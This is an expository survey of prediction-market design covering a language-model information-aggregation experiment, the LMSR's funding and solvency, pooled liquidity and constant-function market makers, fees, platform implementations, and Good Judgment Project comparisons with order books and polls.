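Jian and Sami tested the theory of trading order in a laboratory in 2010. According to Gao and colleagues, some participants had conditionally independent information and others had unconditionally independent information. Some markets had a fixed trading order that everyone knew in advance, and in others the order was open. When the order was fixed, participants behaved strategically in the way Chen and colleagues had predicted. Gao and colleagues conclude that behaviour depends heavily on whether traders think about what the others know.

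*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* tested how well language models do this kind of thinking. Three agents traded in a fixed order through an LMSR with b set to £100. Each had £1,000, enough to move the price from 50% to above 99.9%, so budgets did not seriously limit their trading. They traded on whether a company would meet a profit target, which depended on three Yes-or-No signals, each with a 50% chance of Yes. Each agent knew the rule that linked the signals to the answer but saw only some of the signals.

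There were four versions of the question:

- in the easy one, the answer was Yes if at least two signals were Yes, and all three were;
- in the medium one, all three signals had to be Yes, but the third was No;
- in the hard one, all three had to be Yes, and they were;
- in the very hard one, exactly two had to be Yes, but all three were, and each agent saw the two signals that belonged to the others.

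If every agent traded honestly and understood the others' trades, the price would reach the right answer by the third trade. In the very hard version, this takes some subtle reasoning. We call the signals A, B and C.

1. The first agent sees that B and C are both Yes. The answer depends on A, so the agent sets the price at 50%. This tells the others that B and C are not both No, since the price would then be zero.
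2. The second agent sees that A and C are both Yes and also leaves the price at 50%. If C were No, this agent would have known that B was Yes, and so would have known the answer. The unchanged price therefore reveals that C is Yes.
3. The third agent sees that A and B are Yes and has now learned that C is too. All three are Yes, so the answer is No and the price should fall to zero.

The main experiment, in January 2026, covered 3,500 markets and eight models. An extension in April covered 576 markets with three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were four teams, one for each model and one with all three. The table compares them with the four most capable teams from the first 1,772 markets in January. A market counts as correct if its final price was within 10 percentage points of the truth.

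| Version | Honest price after each trade | Correct in January, top four teams | Correct in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75%, 100%, 100% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 25%, 50%, 0% | 86.8% | 100.0% |
| Hard | 25%, 50%, 100% | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 50%, 50%, 0% | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The April models were better at everything except the very hard version, where 66.0% of their markets finished within 10 points of 50%. But they were less likely to be confidently wrong. The final price was more than 90 points from the truth in 10.4% of these markets, compared with 30.3% for all the January teams.

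All four questions were separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem the price would eventually be right if the agents were fully rational and could trade forever. These markets lasted only three, six or nine rounds, with one trade per round. Strategic delay is still a poor explanation for the failures. In a three-round market each agent trades only once, so it does best by reporting honestly, and the longer markets in January were not significantly more or less accurate. More likely, the agents failed to work out what the earlier trades revealed.

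Honest trading would have earned each agent £25 on average, but in the first January markets the average agent lost £46. Adjusted for other differences between markets, the results were a loss of about £58 for the first agent, a loss of about £100 for the second and a gain of about £20 for the third.

In half of the markets, agents were told to maximize their profit over all rounds, and in the other half they were told to consider only the current round. In January this made no significant difference to accuracy. Ostrovsky's theorem predicts the same result for rational traders, but the agents' public comments suggest that they weren't planning ahead at all. They were more likely to reveal their signals truthfully in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end. This was true of round 6 even in nine-round markets, where the agent trading in that round still had another turn.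 In those markets, the first two agents had their last turns in rounds 7 and 8, when revealing their signals could no longer reduce their profit, but they were no more truthful then.

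## What the single operator does, and why designers wanted to replace it

In Hanson's design, one operator does almost everything except trade. Before the market opens, the operator has to:

- choose the question, define the possible outcomes and arrange for someone to judge which of them happened;
- post a starting forecast;
- choose b;
- set aside enough money to cover the worst-case loss.

While the market is open, the operator holds traders' deposits, checks that they can cover their bets and computes prices. At the end it pays the winners.

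Nine years before the LMSR, Hanson (1993) proposed a plan that separated some of these jobs. It would use "information prizes" to pay for research on questions such as how far sea levels would rise at various levels of greenhouse emissions. A patron would pick the question and give a fixed sum to a "dumb broker", which would offer to buy or sell a set number of shares at each step on a ladder of prices.

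Suppose the price is 50 cents, and a broker offers to sell one share at every whole cent from 51 to 99 and to buy one at every whole cent from 1 to 49. If traders learn the answer and take every profitable offer, the broker loses $12.25 whether the answer is Yes or No. The LMSR works like this broker, but with infinitely many price steps and larger offers near $0 and $1. With b set to $100, it sells about 4 shares as the price rises from 50 to 51 cents, and about 70 as it rises from 98 to 99.

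In the 1993 plan, financial institutions would issue the shares and independent judges would settle the question. The judges' fee could come out of the payoffs. If traders held 1,000 complete sets of shares and the judges charged $50, each winning share would pay 95 cents. To keep the judges honest, Hanson suggested making them spend part of their fee betting that a later, more careful panel would agree with them.

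The LMSR didn't strictly require a single funder either. In 2003 Hanson wrote of "patrons" and allowed for new questions if more money arrived. But he didn't explain how patrons could share a profit, or how one could leave early.

### How much cash the operator needs

LMSR prices depend on b and the share counts, but not on how much money the operator has. Amini, Bichuch and Feinstein (2025) point this out in *Decentralized Prediction Markets and Sports Books*. An operator with $40 and another with $1,000 would quote the same prices if both set b to $100. But if traders raised Yes from 50% to 90%, the operator who started with $40 would have $200.94, including traders' payments, and would owe $219.72 if the answer was Yes.

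To be sure of paying every winner in a market that opens at equal prices, the operator needs at least b ln n in cash. Therefore

b ≤ cash / ln n.

With equal opening prices, an operator who has $100 can safely set b no higher than $144.27 for two outcomes, $43.43 for ten and $14.48 for a thousand. If the opening prices are unequal, the limit is the cash divided by ln(1/min oᵢ), where min oᵢ is the lowest opening price. If the same operator opens a yes-or-no market at 90%, the lower price is 10%, so the limit is $43.43.

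Amini and colleagues show that an operator who meets this condition at the start stays solvent throughout. The cost function also gives the amount needed at any later moment. If outcome i happens, the operator owes qᵢ on the shares it has already sold, and future trades could cost it almost b ln(1/pᵢ) more. Since b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q), the total is

qᵢ + b ln(1/pᵢ) = C(q),

which is the same for every outcome. An operator that starts with b ln n and collects the cost of each trade always has exactly C(q). In the earlier market with two traders, that was $91.63 after the second trade. The operator therefore has no spare cash to withdraw until the market settles, even if trading has gone its way so far.

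### Three separate changes

Designers have tried changing the original arrangement by letting b vary, letting many people provide the money, and removing the party that everyone has to trust. These changes are easy to confuse because cryptocurrency exchanges such as Uniswap make all three at once. Uniswap runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, and anyone can add money to its market makers or withdraw it, which changes their depth.

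Designers can also make each change alone. The liquidity-sensitive market maker of 2010 lets b grow but has one operator. Ten companies could jointly fund an LMSR with a fixed b and ask a university to run it. One person could fund an LMSR with a fixed b and have a blockchain program hold the money.

In *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets*, Bhaskara, Frongillo and colleagues (2023) focus on funding. They separate the mechanism that sets prices from the liquidity providers who supply the money and bear the risk. They knew of no earlier scheme that did this for prediction markets, although decentralized finance (financial services that run on blockchains) already did.

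### Guessing how much people will trade

Designers wanted b to vary because the operator has to choose it before knowing how much interest a question will attract, and that interest can be very uneven. Othman and colleagues noted in 2010 that some contracts on Intrade, then one of the largest prediction markets, drew millions of dollars in trades while thousands of others drew little.

The problem is worse on a site where users create the questions. Shabashev (2025), in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, argues that the LMSR is hard to use across many different user-created markets because b controls both the depth and the possible loss. In any yes-or-no market that opens at 50%, a bet equal to the operator's worst-case loss moves the price to 75%. If a site divides $1,000 equally among 1,000 such markets to cover losses, a $1 bet is enough to move the price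 that far.

The operator could choose a large b for every market. If nobody trades, this costs nothing because the final price equals the opening price, although the operator still has to keep the money in reserve. In busier markets, the operator can pay a lot for very little useful information. Bayesian Investor recalls that in one year of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme on forecasting world events, traders could make good money by moving prices from their starting values in a fairly obvious direction. Much of the market maker's reward went to what he calls "low-value information".

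Better starting forecasts would have prevented this without changing b. Letting b vary helps with the part of the problem that the operator can't foresee, and the operator can still supply all the money.

### Who should pay

The main reason to let many people fund the market is that a public forecast is a public good, which people can use whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose ten towns on the same river would each pay $20 for a flood forecast, and a market with b at $100 would cost at most $69.31. The forecast is worth $200 to the towns together, but no town would buy it alone. If nine towns split the cost, each pays at most $7.70 and the tenth gets the forecast for free, so every town would prefer to let the others pay.

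Hanson recognized this problem in 2003. He expected too little information on some topics because potential patrons would free-ride on one another, and he thought subsidizing traders there would make sense if someone could identify the topics. He expected too much information on other topics because people would trade to show off, and he would have taxed traders on those.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin raised the same difficulty in February 2026. According to the cryptocurrency news site MyToken, he used the term "info buyers" for organizations that run loss-making market makers to learn something. HODL FM, another such site, reports his view that these buyers face a public goods problem because everybody benefits from the information they fund.

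A shared pool makes it easier to contribute, but it doesn't remove the temptation to let others pay. If only five of the ten towns put in $6.93 each, they can still have a market with b at $50. A sixth town that adds $6.93 raises b to $60, but it alone pays for an increase that benefits all ten towns. The pool will probably remain smaller than the towns would choose under a binding agreement.

Othman and colleagues point out that an LMSR operator loses money whenever the final prices are better than the opening ones, and there would be little reason to run a market that didn't improve the forecast. Contributors to a useful market should therefore expect a loss, which makes them harder to find. Dividing the loss among ten funders reduces each share but not the total.

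People who supply liquidity don't always lose money. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a regulated, real-money US exchange that uses an order book. In markets about a particular person or company, makers, who post the offers that other traders accept, earned an average of 1.91 cents per share. They won on 63.4% of shares, gaining 16.34 cents on each, and lost 23.13 cents on each of the rest.

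These were also the markets where better-informed traders had the most effect. For example, the price of "Will Jeff Bezos attend the Super Bowl?" fell from about 70 cents to 30 after members of a student fraternity learned of the family's plans, and the answer was No. Makers profited overall because other people consistently paid too much for Yes shares. In markets on share indices, economic statistics and asset prices, where this tendency to overpay was weaker, makers earned 0.82 cents per share.

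An LMSR operator wouldn't necessarily make the same profit. Suppose b is $100, overconfident traders raise Yes from 50% to 70%, and the answer is No. If trading stops there, the operator gains $51.08 from them. If informed traders lower the price to 30% before trading stops, they make $84.73 and the operator loses $33.65 overall. For a given outcome, the operator's profit or loss depends only on the opening and final prices. The operator therefore keeps the money from traders' mistakes only if those mistakes are still in the final price, which is bad for a sponsor who wants a good forecast.

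Fees are a more suitable source of income. Othman and colleagues consider an LMSR that adds, say, 3% to the cost of every trade. With b at $100, the fees would cover the worst-case loss in a yes-or-no market once trades totaled about $2,310. A single operator could charge these fees too, so the expected loss is a reason to charge fees rather than to have many funders. But fees also give outsiders a reason to help fund the market, since outsiders can be paid for taking on risk.

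In the original LMSR, an outsider can't deepen an open market just by giving the operator cash. Prices don't depend on how much cash the operator holds, so the money would sit in reserve unless the operator also raised b, and raising b carelessly moves the price or gives someone a riskless profit. Amini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier work on prediction markets that let people add liquidity after a market opened, although Bhaskara and colleagues had already proposed a scheme in which providers could update their contributions.

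Amini and colleagues expect fees to draw investors to volatile markets, so that depth appears where people want to trade. Kalshi offers some support for this, since Bartlett and O'Hara report that the exchange attributes only about 5% of matches to big institutional market makers and the rest to more than 2,000 smaller ones, some of them individuals. But investors seeking fees will choose popular questions, and ForkLog reports Buterin's complaint that prediction markets were already shifting towards sports and short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices. Hanson designed the LMSR partly for questions that hardly anyone trades. Such a question, for example one about the side effects of an obscure drug, would still need a sponsor.

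### Trusting the operator

Traders in an ordinary LMSR have to trust the operator to keep their deposits safe, follow the formula and pay out. Schlegel and colleagues note that the organizer of a prediction market is the only liquidity provider and also owes traders their winnings. By contrast, people can use market makers on a blockchain without giving their assets to a custodian.

The risk grows the longer a market runs. Hanson worried in 1993 about whether the judges and financial institutions behind a question would last long enough to settle it. Having many funders adds to the problem, because most of them must then trust someone else with their money, as traders already do. This helps explain why shared funding and blockchains often go together, although a bank or regulated exchange could also hold the money.

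A program can hold deposits, apply a formula and let anyone check that the reserves are at least C(q). But traders still have to trust some person or process to report the result, because the program can't determine on its own whether, for example, Jeff Bezos went to the Super Bowl.

Removing the operator also removes someone who can enforce rules. Bartlett and O'Hara report that Kalshi has penalized a candidate for betting on his own election and a media worker for trading on information that wasn't yet public. A program that accepts every correctly formed trade would have let both keep trading.

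Blockchains also have limited storage and computing power, so market makers on them use simple formulas, as Schlegel and colleagues explain. An LMSR for a few outcomes could be simple enough, but a joint market that has to update a large network of related questions after each trade would be much harder to run there.

### The case for one operator

A sponsor often wants the answer to a particular question but doesn't know who can supply it. Hanson thought patrons could often judge the value of an answer better than they could choose a researcher or a method. A sponsor can also direct the money to the details that matter. Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021) let the designer choose a different b for each level of detail. A town could pay well for forecasts of whether a river will rise above its flood wall, and much less for forecasts of the exact height. Providers seeking fees would have no reason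 to share these priorities.

The sponsor also knows in advance the most it can lose. If it runs 100 yes-or-no markets that open at 50% with b at $144.27, it can lose at most $100 on each, or $10,000 in total, however many people trade. Hanson stressed in 2007 that a market scoring rule costs no more with a group than with an individual.

Having a sole funder also keeps the accounts simple, because that funder bears the whole loss and keeps any profit. If someone else joins after trading has begun, the operator has to work out what share of the pool the new money buys. This is harder because the pool's value depends on the answer; it may be worth $90 if the answer is Yes and $40 if it is No.

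Most objections to a single operator don't hold inside a firm. The firm can keep the forecast to itself, so nobody outside can free-ride on it. Employees already rely on the firm to pay their wages, and paying for information is an ordinary business expense. Othman and colleagues' list of early LMSR users includes Microsoft, Yahoo, Carnegie Mellon University and the start-ups Inkling Markets and Consensus Point. Shabashev has doubts about user-created markets but considers the rule valuable for curated ones.

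With play money, the operator can issue all the points it needs. Traders compete for reputation, and Hanson observed that when the reward is bragging rights, the real patron is the audience that the winners impress. The popularity of play money also suggests that few organizations wanted to pay cash for forecasts. Nearly all real-money markets run at a profit, which Othman and colleagues thought helped explain why most LMSR markets used virtual currency.

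## Funding the market maker from many providers

When a new provider joins after people have placed bets, Amini and colleagues work out what the provider's money buys by tracking what the pool would hold after each outcome.

In the earlier yes-or-no market, b is $100 and the pool starts with $69.31. Once traders have raised the price from 50% to 70% by buying 84.73 Yes shares for $51.08, the pool has $120.40 in cash. It pays out $84.73 and keeps $35.67 if the answer is Yes, and keeps all $120.40 if the answer is No.

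Write vᵢ for what the pool keeps if outcome i happens. A pool that starts with b ln n always has C(q) in cash and owes qᵢ, so vᵢ = C(q) − qᵢ. By the price formula, this equals −b ln pᵢ, and therefore

pᵢ = exp(−vᵢ/b).

If every vᵢ and b grow by the same factor, all the prices stay the same.

### Joining and leaving

A newcomer can therefore join by adding assets worth a fraction t of the pool's value in every outcome. The newcomer then owns t/(1 + t) of the enlarged pool, and b rises to (1 + t)b.

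To double the pool in the example, the newcomer pays in $120.40 and takes 84.73 Yes shares. This adds $35.67 to the pool if the answer is Yes and $120.40 if it is No. The pool is now worth $71.33 if Yes and $240.79 if No, b is $200, and the price is still 70%. If nobody trades again, the newcomer gets back $120.40 either way, as half of the pool plus any payout on the shares.

Suppose instead that traders push the price up to 90%. Leaving fees aside, the two providers do as follows:

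| | Paid in | Gets back if Yes | Gets back if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original funder | $69.31 | $10.54 | $230.26 |
| Newcomer | $120.40 | $95.27 | $230.26 |

The newcomer loses $25.13 if the answer is Yes and gains $109.86 if it is No, the same as an operator who opened a separate market at 70% with b at $100. Any gain or loss from the earlier move from 50% to 70% stays with the original funder.

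Trading gets cheaper as the pool grows. If the pool grows by a fraction t, a bet x that used to cost C(x) costs (1 + t)C(x/(1 + t)). Doubling the pool is like splitting each order between two identical market makers, so neither moves its price as far. At a price of 70%, a newcomer who doubles the pool lowers the cost of 100 Yes shares from $78.97 to $74.88.

Providers can leave by the same rule in reverse. If the newcomer leaves when the price is 90%, they take half of the pool's value in each outcome, which is $10.54 in cash and 219.72 No shares. The price stays at 90% and b returns to $100. With the 84.73 Yes shares they already held, the newcomer now has the equivalent of $95.27 in cash and 134.99 No shares. This is worth $108.77 at current prices, so they are down $11.63. They no longer share in the pool's gains and losses, but they still have a bet on No unless they sell those shares.

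### Why plain cash moves the price

Letting the newcomer put in cash and take no shares would change the prices, though it would be simpler. Cash adds the same amount to the pool in every outcome, which brings the ratios between the pool's values in different outcomes closer to 1, and the prices depend on those ratios.

Amini and colleagues show that any deposit buys a unique fraction of the pool, which they calculate from the market maker's cost function. Under the LMSR, adding $69.31 in cash to a pool worth $35.67 if Yes wins or $120.40 if No wins would give the newcomer 1.06 parts for each existing part. It would raise b to $206.34 and lower the price of Yes from 70% to 60.1%, although nobody has learned anything. Bets on No would become more expensive, rising from 30 cents to almost 40 cents a share. A trader who still believed Yes had a 70% chance could expect to make about $4.35 from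 the pool by moving the price back to 70%.

Before the first trade, the pool is worth the same in every outcome, so if the market opens at equal prices, a cash deposit is already proportional to the pool's value in each outcome and doesn't change prices.

### Which results cover the LMSR

Amini and colleagues' market makers resemble Chen and Pennock's cautious dealer, but their main theorems require the dealer's satisfaction to fall without limit as the money left after any outcome approaches zero. The logarithm of wealth meets this condition, but the LMSR's −exp(−m/b) is still finite when the pool is empty.

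A market maker that meets this requirement can always pay the winners, no matter how much money it starts with, whereas an LMSR can always pay them only if b is low enough for its cash.

The pooling results also hold for the LMSR, provided that b rises with the size of the pool. Their proofs assume a convex cost function that charges more for larger payoffs, $1 for a guaranteed payoff of $1, and nothing for an empty trade. The LMSR's cost function has all of these properties.

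Other utility functions can also handle infinitely many outcomes, where the LMSR's worst-case loss is infinite. In one simulation by Amini and colleagues, a $100 pool backed bets on the future price of an asset and could never lose more than that $100. Traders bought put options, which pay the shortfall if the price ends below $1. The first 50 cost an average of 11.03 cents each, and the first 100 cost an average of 11.66 cents each. The standard Black–Scholes formula gives 9.97 cents, but it assumes that the seller can hedge by trading the asset, which the pool couldn't do.

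### Exchanges that use no cash

Cryptocurrency exchanges faced the same problem of shared funding, and many solved it with a constant-function market maker. Such a market maker holds reserves of several assets and accepts any trade that leaves some function of the reserves unchanged. Uniswap's original rule keeps the product of two reserves constant.

Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, proved that these exchanges and cost-function prediction markets are equivalent. They observed that a prediction market doesn't need cash, because a complete set of shares is always worth $1.

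In the example, the pool starts with 69.31 Yes and 69.31 No shares instead of $69.31. A trader turns $51.08 into 51.08 complete sets, then gives the pool the No shares for 33.65 Yes shares. The trader now has 84.73 Yes shares, as before. The pool has 35.67 Yes and 120.40 No shares, so it will be worth $35.67 if the outcome is Yes and $120.40 if it is No. Throughout the trade, exp(−Yes shares/b) + exp(−No shares/b) stays at 1.

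In general, a cost function C gives an exchange that keeps

φ(v) = −C(−v)

constant, where v is the list of reserves. In the other direction, C(q) is the smallest amount of cash that lets the exchange owe the shares q and still have a φ no lower than at the start. If φ is increasing and never curves upwards, the resulting C has the properties of a good prediction market, and the reverse is also true. Every such exchange therefore has its own proper scoring rule, even though its designers may have wanted only to help people swap tokens.

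It is easy to leave out the minus signs when applying the LMSR to a pool's reserves. Wang (2020) did so in *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)*, when arguing that the LMSR suits decentralized exchanges badly. In his example, b is 1 and the pool has 1,000 coins each of A and B. A trader buys 5 coins of A for 0.69 of B, and can then buy the other 995 for less than 0.01 of B. Buying A makes A cheaper here because the calculation uses the pool's reserves in place of the shares sold. With the signs corrected, 0.69 of B buys only 0.40 of A, and the price of A in terms of B triples.

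### An LMSR that scales with its reserves

Simply converting the LMSR in this way leaves b fixed, so a pool that starts with too little can run out of shares. Frongillo and colleagues therefore derive b from the reserves, as the number that solves

Σᵢ exp(−vᵢ/b) = 1.

A pool with 35.67 Yes and 120.40 No shares has b = $100, and one with twice as many of each has b = $200. A pool with one share of each has b = $1.44, so its prices move fast enough to keep it from running out of shares. Trades without fees don't change b, so between deposits the pool is an ordinary LMSR.

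There is no general formula for b in terms of the reserves, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. Angeris, Chitra and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Geometry of Constant Function Market Makers* that every exchange of this kind has a version of its function that doubles when all the reserves double, and that a simple search can calculate it. On a blockchain, where computation is expensive, Frongillo and colleagues suggest that traders calculate the new b themselves, so that the program would only have to check that the sum is close enough to 1.

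They also suggest leaving fees in the reserves, so that b increases with every trade. They conjecture that this gives up only one of the five properties that Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues proved incompatible in 2014, the vanishing bid-ask spread.

### The constant-product rule

For a yes-or-no market, the constant-product rule keeps the number of Yes shares in the pool times the number of No shares at a constant k². The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total. By Frongillo and colleagues' conversion, the cost function is

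C(q) = ½[q₁ + q₂ + √(4k² + (q₁ − q₂)²)].

Before Uniswap existed, Chen and Pennock derived this formula for a dealer whose satisfaction is the logarithm of wealth. The matching scoring rule pays −k√((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) if outcome i happens. Machine-learning researchers knew this rule as a loss function for boosting, a method that combines many weak predictors.

Both this rule and the LMSR can lose almost the whole pool but no more. They differ in how quickly they lose it and in where they provide depth. With $69.31 in each pool, an opening price of 50% and no fees, they compare as follows:

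| Final price of Yes | Cost to traders, LMSR | Cost to traders, constant product | Pool's loss if Yes, LMSR | Pool's loss if Yes, constant product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $51.08 | $36.57 | $33.65 | $23.94 |
| 90% | $160.94 | $138.63 | $58.78 | $46.21 |
| 99% | $391.20 | $620.36 | $68.31 | $62.35 |

At 50%, one share moves the LMSR's price by 0.25 percentage points and the constant-product price by 0.36. The LMSR is deeper for prices between about 14% and 86%, and the constant-product rule is deeper outside that range. If the market settles near certainty, a provider loses less with the constant-product rule, but the loss is still large. In Shabashev's example, a pool starts with 100 shares on each side and ends with 10 Yes and 1,000 No. If the answer is Yes, the provider has lost 90% of the money. An LMSR pool of the same size, at the same final price of 99%, would have lost 98.6%.

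The constant-product rule makes shared funding especially simple. Its prices depend only on the ratio of the reserves, so a proportional deposit leaves prices unchanged without adjusting the formula. Schlegel and colleagues point out that this scaling makes providers' claims interchangeable. An exchange can issue identical tokens for them, which owners can sell or use as collateral. With b fixed, the LMSR's prices depend instead on the differences between reserves, so every deposit must also change b.

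### Charging fees

Amini and colleagues charge fees only on the uncertain part of a bet. If a bundle x would normally cost C(x), and the least it can pay is min x, the trader pays

(1 + γ)C(x) − γ min x,

where γ is the fee rate. Someone who buys a Yes share could get nothing for it, so the fee applies to the whole price. At a price of 70% and a fee of 1%, a very small purchase costs 70.7 cents a share.

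Someone who sells a Yes share short at 70 cents may have to pay $1, so the amount at risk is 30 cents. The fee is 0.3 cents, so the seller receives 69.7 cents. Buying a No share would cost 30.3 cents and lead to the same profit or loss, so neither form of the bet is cheaper.

Fees end full path independence, because a trader who buys shares and sells them back pays the providers a fee each way. In the pool with b at $200 and a price of 70%, a trader who buys 100 Yes shares pays a fee of 75 cents on top of the $74.88, and another 25 cents to sell them back. A round trip in Q shares always costs γQ in fees. Splitting a purchase into smaller ones still doesn't change the total.

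The fees go directly to the providers and not into the pool, so they don't affect later prices. But they may be small. When traders raised the price from 70% to 90% in the earlier example, they spent $219.72, and a 1% fee would have brought in $2.20. The newcomer would have received half of that, $1.10, but would lose $25.13 if the answer is Yes. To cover that loss, the pool would need about $5,000 of trading, most of it in both directions.

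### The Super Bowl test

Amini and colleagues estimated what providers might have earned on Super Bowl LVII, the 2023 American football final between Kansas City and Philadelphia. They took two weeks of odds from the sports betting site Bookmaker and assumed that traders would keep the pool's price equal to the middle of the site's spread. They then calculated the trades needed to do this, with a 1% fee.

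They tested the constant-product rule and a variant called Liquid StableSwap, which is deeper around the opening price. They did not test the LMSR. The returns, as a percentage of the money in the pool, were:

| | Constant product | Liquid StableSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Fees before the game | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| Total return, given that Kansas City won | 5.4% | 15.7% |
| Total return if Philadelphia had won | −0.7% | −2.5% |
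| Fee needed to break even on a Philadelphia win | 1.3% | 1.38% |

More than half of the actual profit came from luck rather than fees. The figures imply that Kansas City's price was slightly below 50% when betting closed, so the pool gained when Kansas City won.

The test also favored providers because the price stayed near 50% and betting stopped before the game. If betting had continued until one team was certain to win, traders could have taken almost everything in the pool. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this effect of information and suggest raising fees as the outcome becomes clearer. But Bookmaker changed its odds less often than an automated market maker would, so the test may have missed many small trades and the fees on them.

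In a second test, they simulated random price movements within Bookmaker's spread and let people trade only when correcting the pool's price would be profitable after the fee. A fee of about 1% worked best, with expected returns between 1% and 6% over the two weeks. At 5%, nobody traded. Like the first test, this one left out the providers' losses when the winner becomes known, because it took Bookmaker's final price as the true probability.

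Parshant (2025) compared Polymarket's earlier automated market maker with the order book it later used, and found that providers earned significantly less from the automated market maker because losses when questions were settled wiped out most of their potential profits. Paradigm's *pm-AMM* (2024), a newer design for prediction markets, lets providers adjust their liquidity over time according to the fees they expect and how much of the risk of such losses they want to take.

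### What platforms built

Gnosis wrote blockchain programs for both the LMSR and the constant-product rule. Its paper *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets* compares the two rules using the example of a $10 pool and a trader who spends $10 on Yes at 50%. The LMSR gives the trader 15.85 shares and moves the price to 75%. The constant-product rule gives 15 shares and moves it to 80%. The LMSR can also price several purchases and sales together, whereas Gnosis' constant-product program handles one outcome at a time. But the constant-product rule needs only simple arithmetic, and people can add money while the market is running. Gnosis thought adding money would be hard with the LMSR because there is no elementary formula for b in terms of the pool's shares.

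Kliemann, who designed a pooled LMSR for the blockchain platform Zeitgeist, answered that no such formula is necessary. The program already stores b, so when someone increases the reserves by a fraction t, it can multiply b by 1 + t. A newcomer with $120.40 would buy 120.40 complete sets, deposit 35.67 Yes and 120.40 No shares, and keep 84.73 Yes shares. This is the same transaction as in Amini and colleagues' method.

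Kliemann also had to work out how to divide the fees. A newcomer is entitled to a share of later fees but not of those the pool has already collected, so counting each person's pool shares isn't enough. He used a tree of up to 1,024 providers that records when each joined or left and passes the fees down accordingly. Every deposit must add at least 1% to the pool, which makes it very expensive for one person to fill all the places. Anyone who leaves before the market closes pays a fee of 0.1%.

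Zeitgeist planned a simpler first version with only two outcomes and the market's creator as the only provider. Polkascan's documentation of Zeitgeist's software describes the fuller design, which includes functions for joining and leaving a pool.

Manifold, a site where users create their own markets, avoids the leftover shares. It uses a weighted version of the constant-product rule,

xʷ y¹⁻ʷ = constant,

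where x and y are the numbers of Yes and No shares. To open a market at 80% with $100, a creator under the ordinary rule would deposit 25 Yes and 100 No shares and keep 75 Yes shares. On Manifold, the creator deposits 100 of each and the site sets w to 0.8. The site can also accept cash later and adjust w to hold the price steady, though Kliemann knew of no successful version for more than two outcomes.

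Kliemann considered the leftover shares mostly a cosmetic problem because the two pools have similar slippage. The difference is noticeable for small trades, though, since one share moves the price by 0.26 percentage points in the ordinary pool and 0.16 in the weighted one. But the creator of the weighted pool can lose nearly $100 if the answer is Yes, compared with at most $25 for someone who kept the 75 Yes shares.

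Amini and colleagues knew of no earlier way to add liquidity to an open prediction market. They overlooked Gnosis' constant-product program, whose documentation Frongillo and colleagues date to 2020, and Bhaskara and colleagues' *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning*. Amini and colleagues added a general proof, for many utility functions and for infinitely many outcomes, that proportional deposits leave prices unchanged and make trading cheaper.

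Delphi, a more recent platform from Gensyn, uses an LMSR for bets on which machine-learning model will win a competition. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) describes a shared vault that backs all the platform's markets, with a fixed b for each market. Gensyn was the vault's only funder during testing but planned to let outsiders fund it too.

Unlike a deposit into a proportional pool, a deposit into Delphi's vault doesn't deepen markets that are already open. Someone who deposits d receives d × S/V vault shares, where S is the number of vault shares and V is the vault's value. Gensyn explains that a market's trading profit or loss enters the vault's value only after settlement, so newcomers can pay too much for their shares.

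Suppose the vault backs only the example market, with the price at 70%, and still counts its original $69.31 at full value. A newcomer who deposits another $69.31 gets half of the vault. That half will be worth $52.49 if the answer is Yes and $94.86 if it is No, or $65.20 on average at the market's own probabilities. Before fees, the newcomer therefore loses an average of $4.11 to the existing owner. People who withdraw at full value when a loss is likely would also gain at the expense of those who stay. Gensyn restricts deposits and withdrawals around settlement, but a market's price can move a long way before then.

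## Comparison with order books and other ways of combining forecasts

An LMSR needs a subsidy, whether from one operator or many people, while an order book needs none and a poll needs only people willing to answer. The subsidy is therefore worth paying only if the LMSR forecasts better than these methods or works where they can't.

### A randomized test against an order book

The best direct comparison comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the third season the project randomly assigned 664 people to an order book and 679 to an LMSR. Both groups traded on the same 147 questions, and each person started with $10,000 in play money. Each share paid $100 if the event happened.

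The project set b at 250 shares for every question, equivalent to $25,000 because a share could pay $100. The market maker could therefore lose up to $17,329 in play money on a yes-or-no question that opened at 50%. A trader who spent the whole starting balance on one such question could move the price to 66.5%.

The LMSR's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.211, compared with 0.245 for the order book (lower is better). If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2.4% of the time. The LMSR's advantage didn't come from more trading, since both markets received about 300 orders per question and the median number of traders was 74 for the LMSR and 80 for the order book.

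Hanson designed the LMSR for thin markets, and its advantage tended to be larger on questions with fewer traders. But the correlation was only 0.17, and people chose which questions to trade, so the unpopular ones may have differed in other ways. Timing gives some further support. In a model that Atanasov and colleagues fitted to the daily scores, the LMSR's lead shrank from 0.043 when a question opened to 0.009 just before the answer was known. But the lead didn't shrink significantly when they measured time by the days remaining instead of the proportion elapsed.

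The evidence for the overall advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence for what causes it. Even the less active questions in this tournament had more traders than many company markets would be likely to have.

### Markets and polls

A prediction poll asks people for probabilities, scores each person individually and combines the answers with a formula. In the fourth season, the project used 136 questions to compare LMSR markets with polls in which people worked in teams. It ran each system with ordinary forecasters and with forecasters who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season.

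| Average Brier score | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team poll, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

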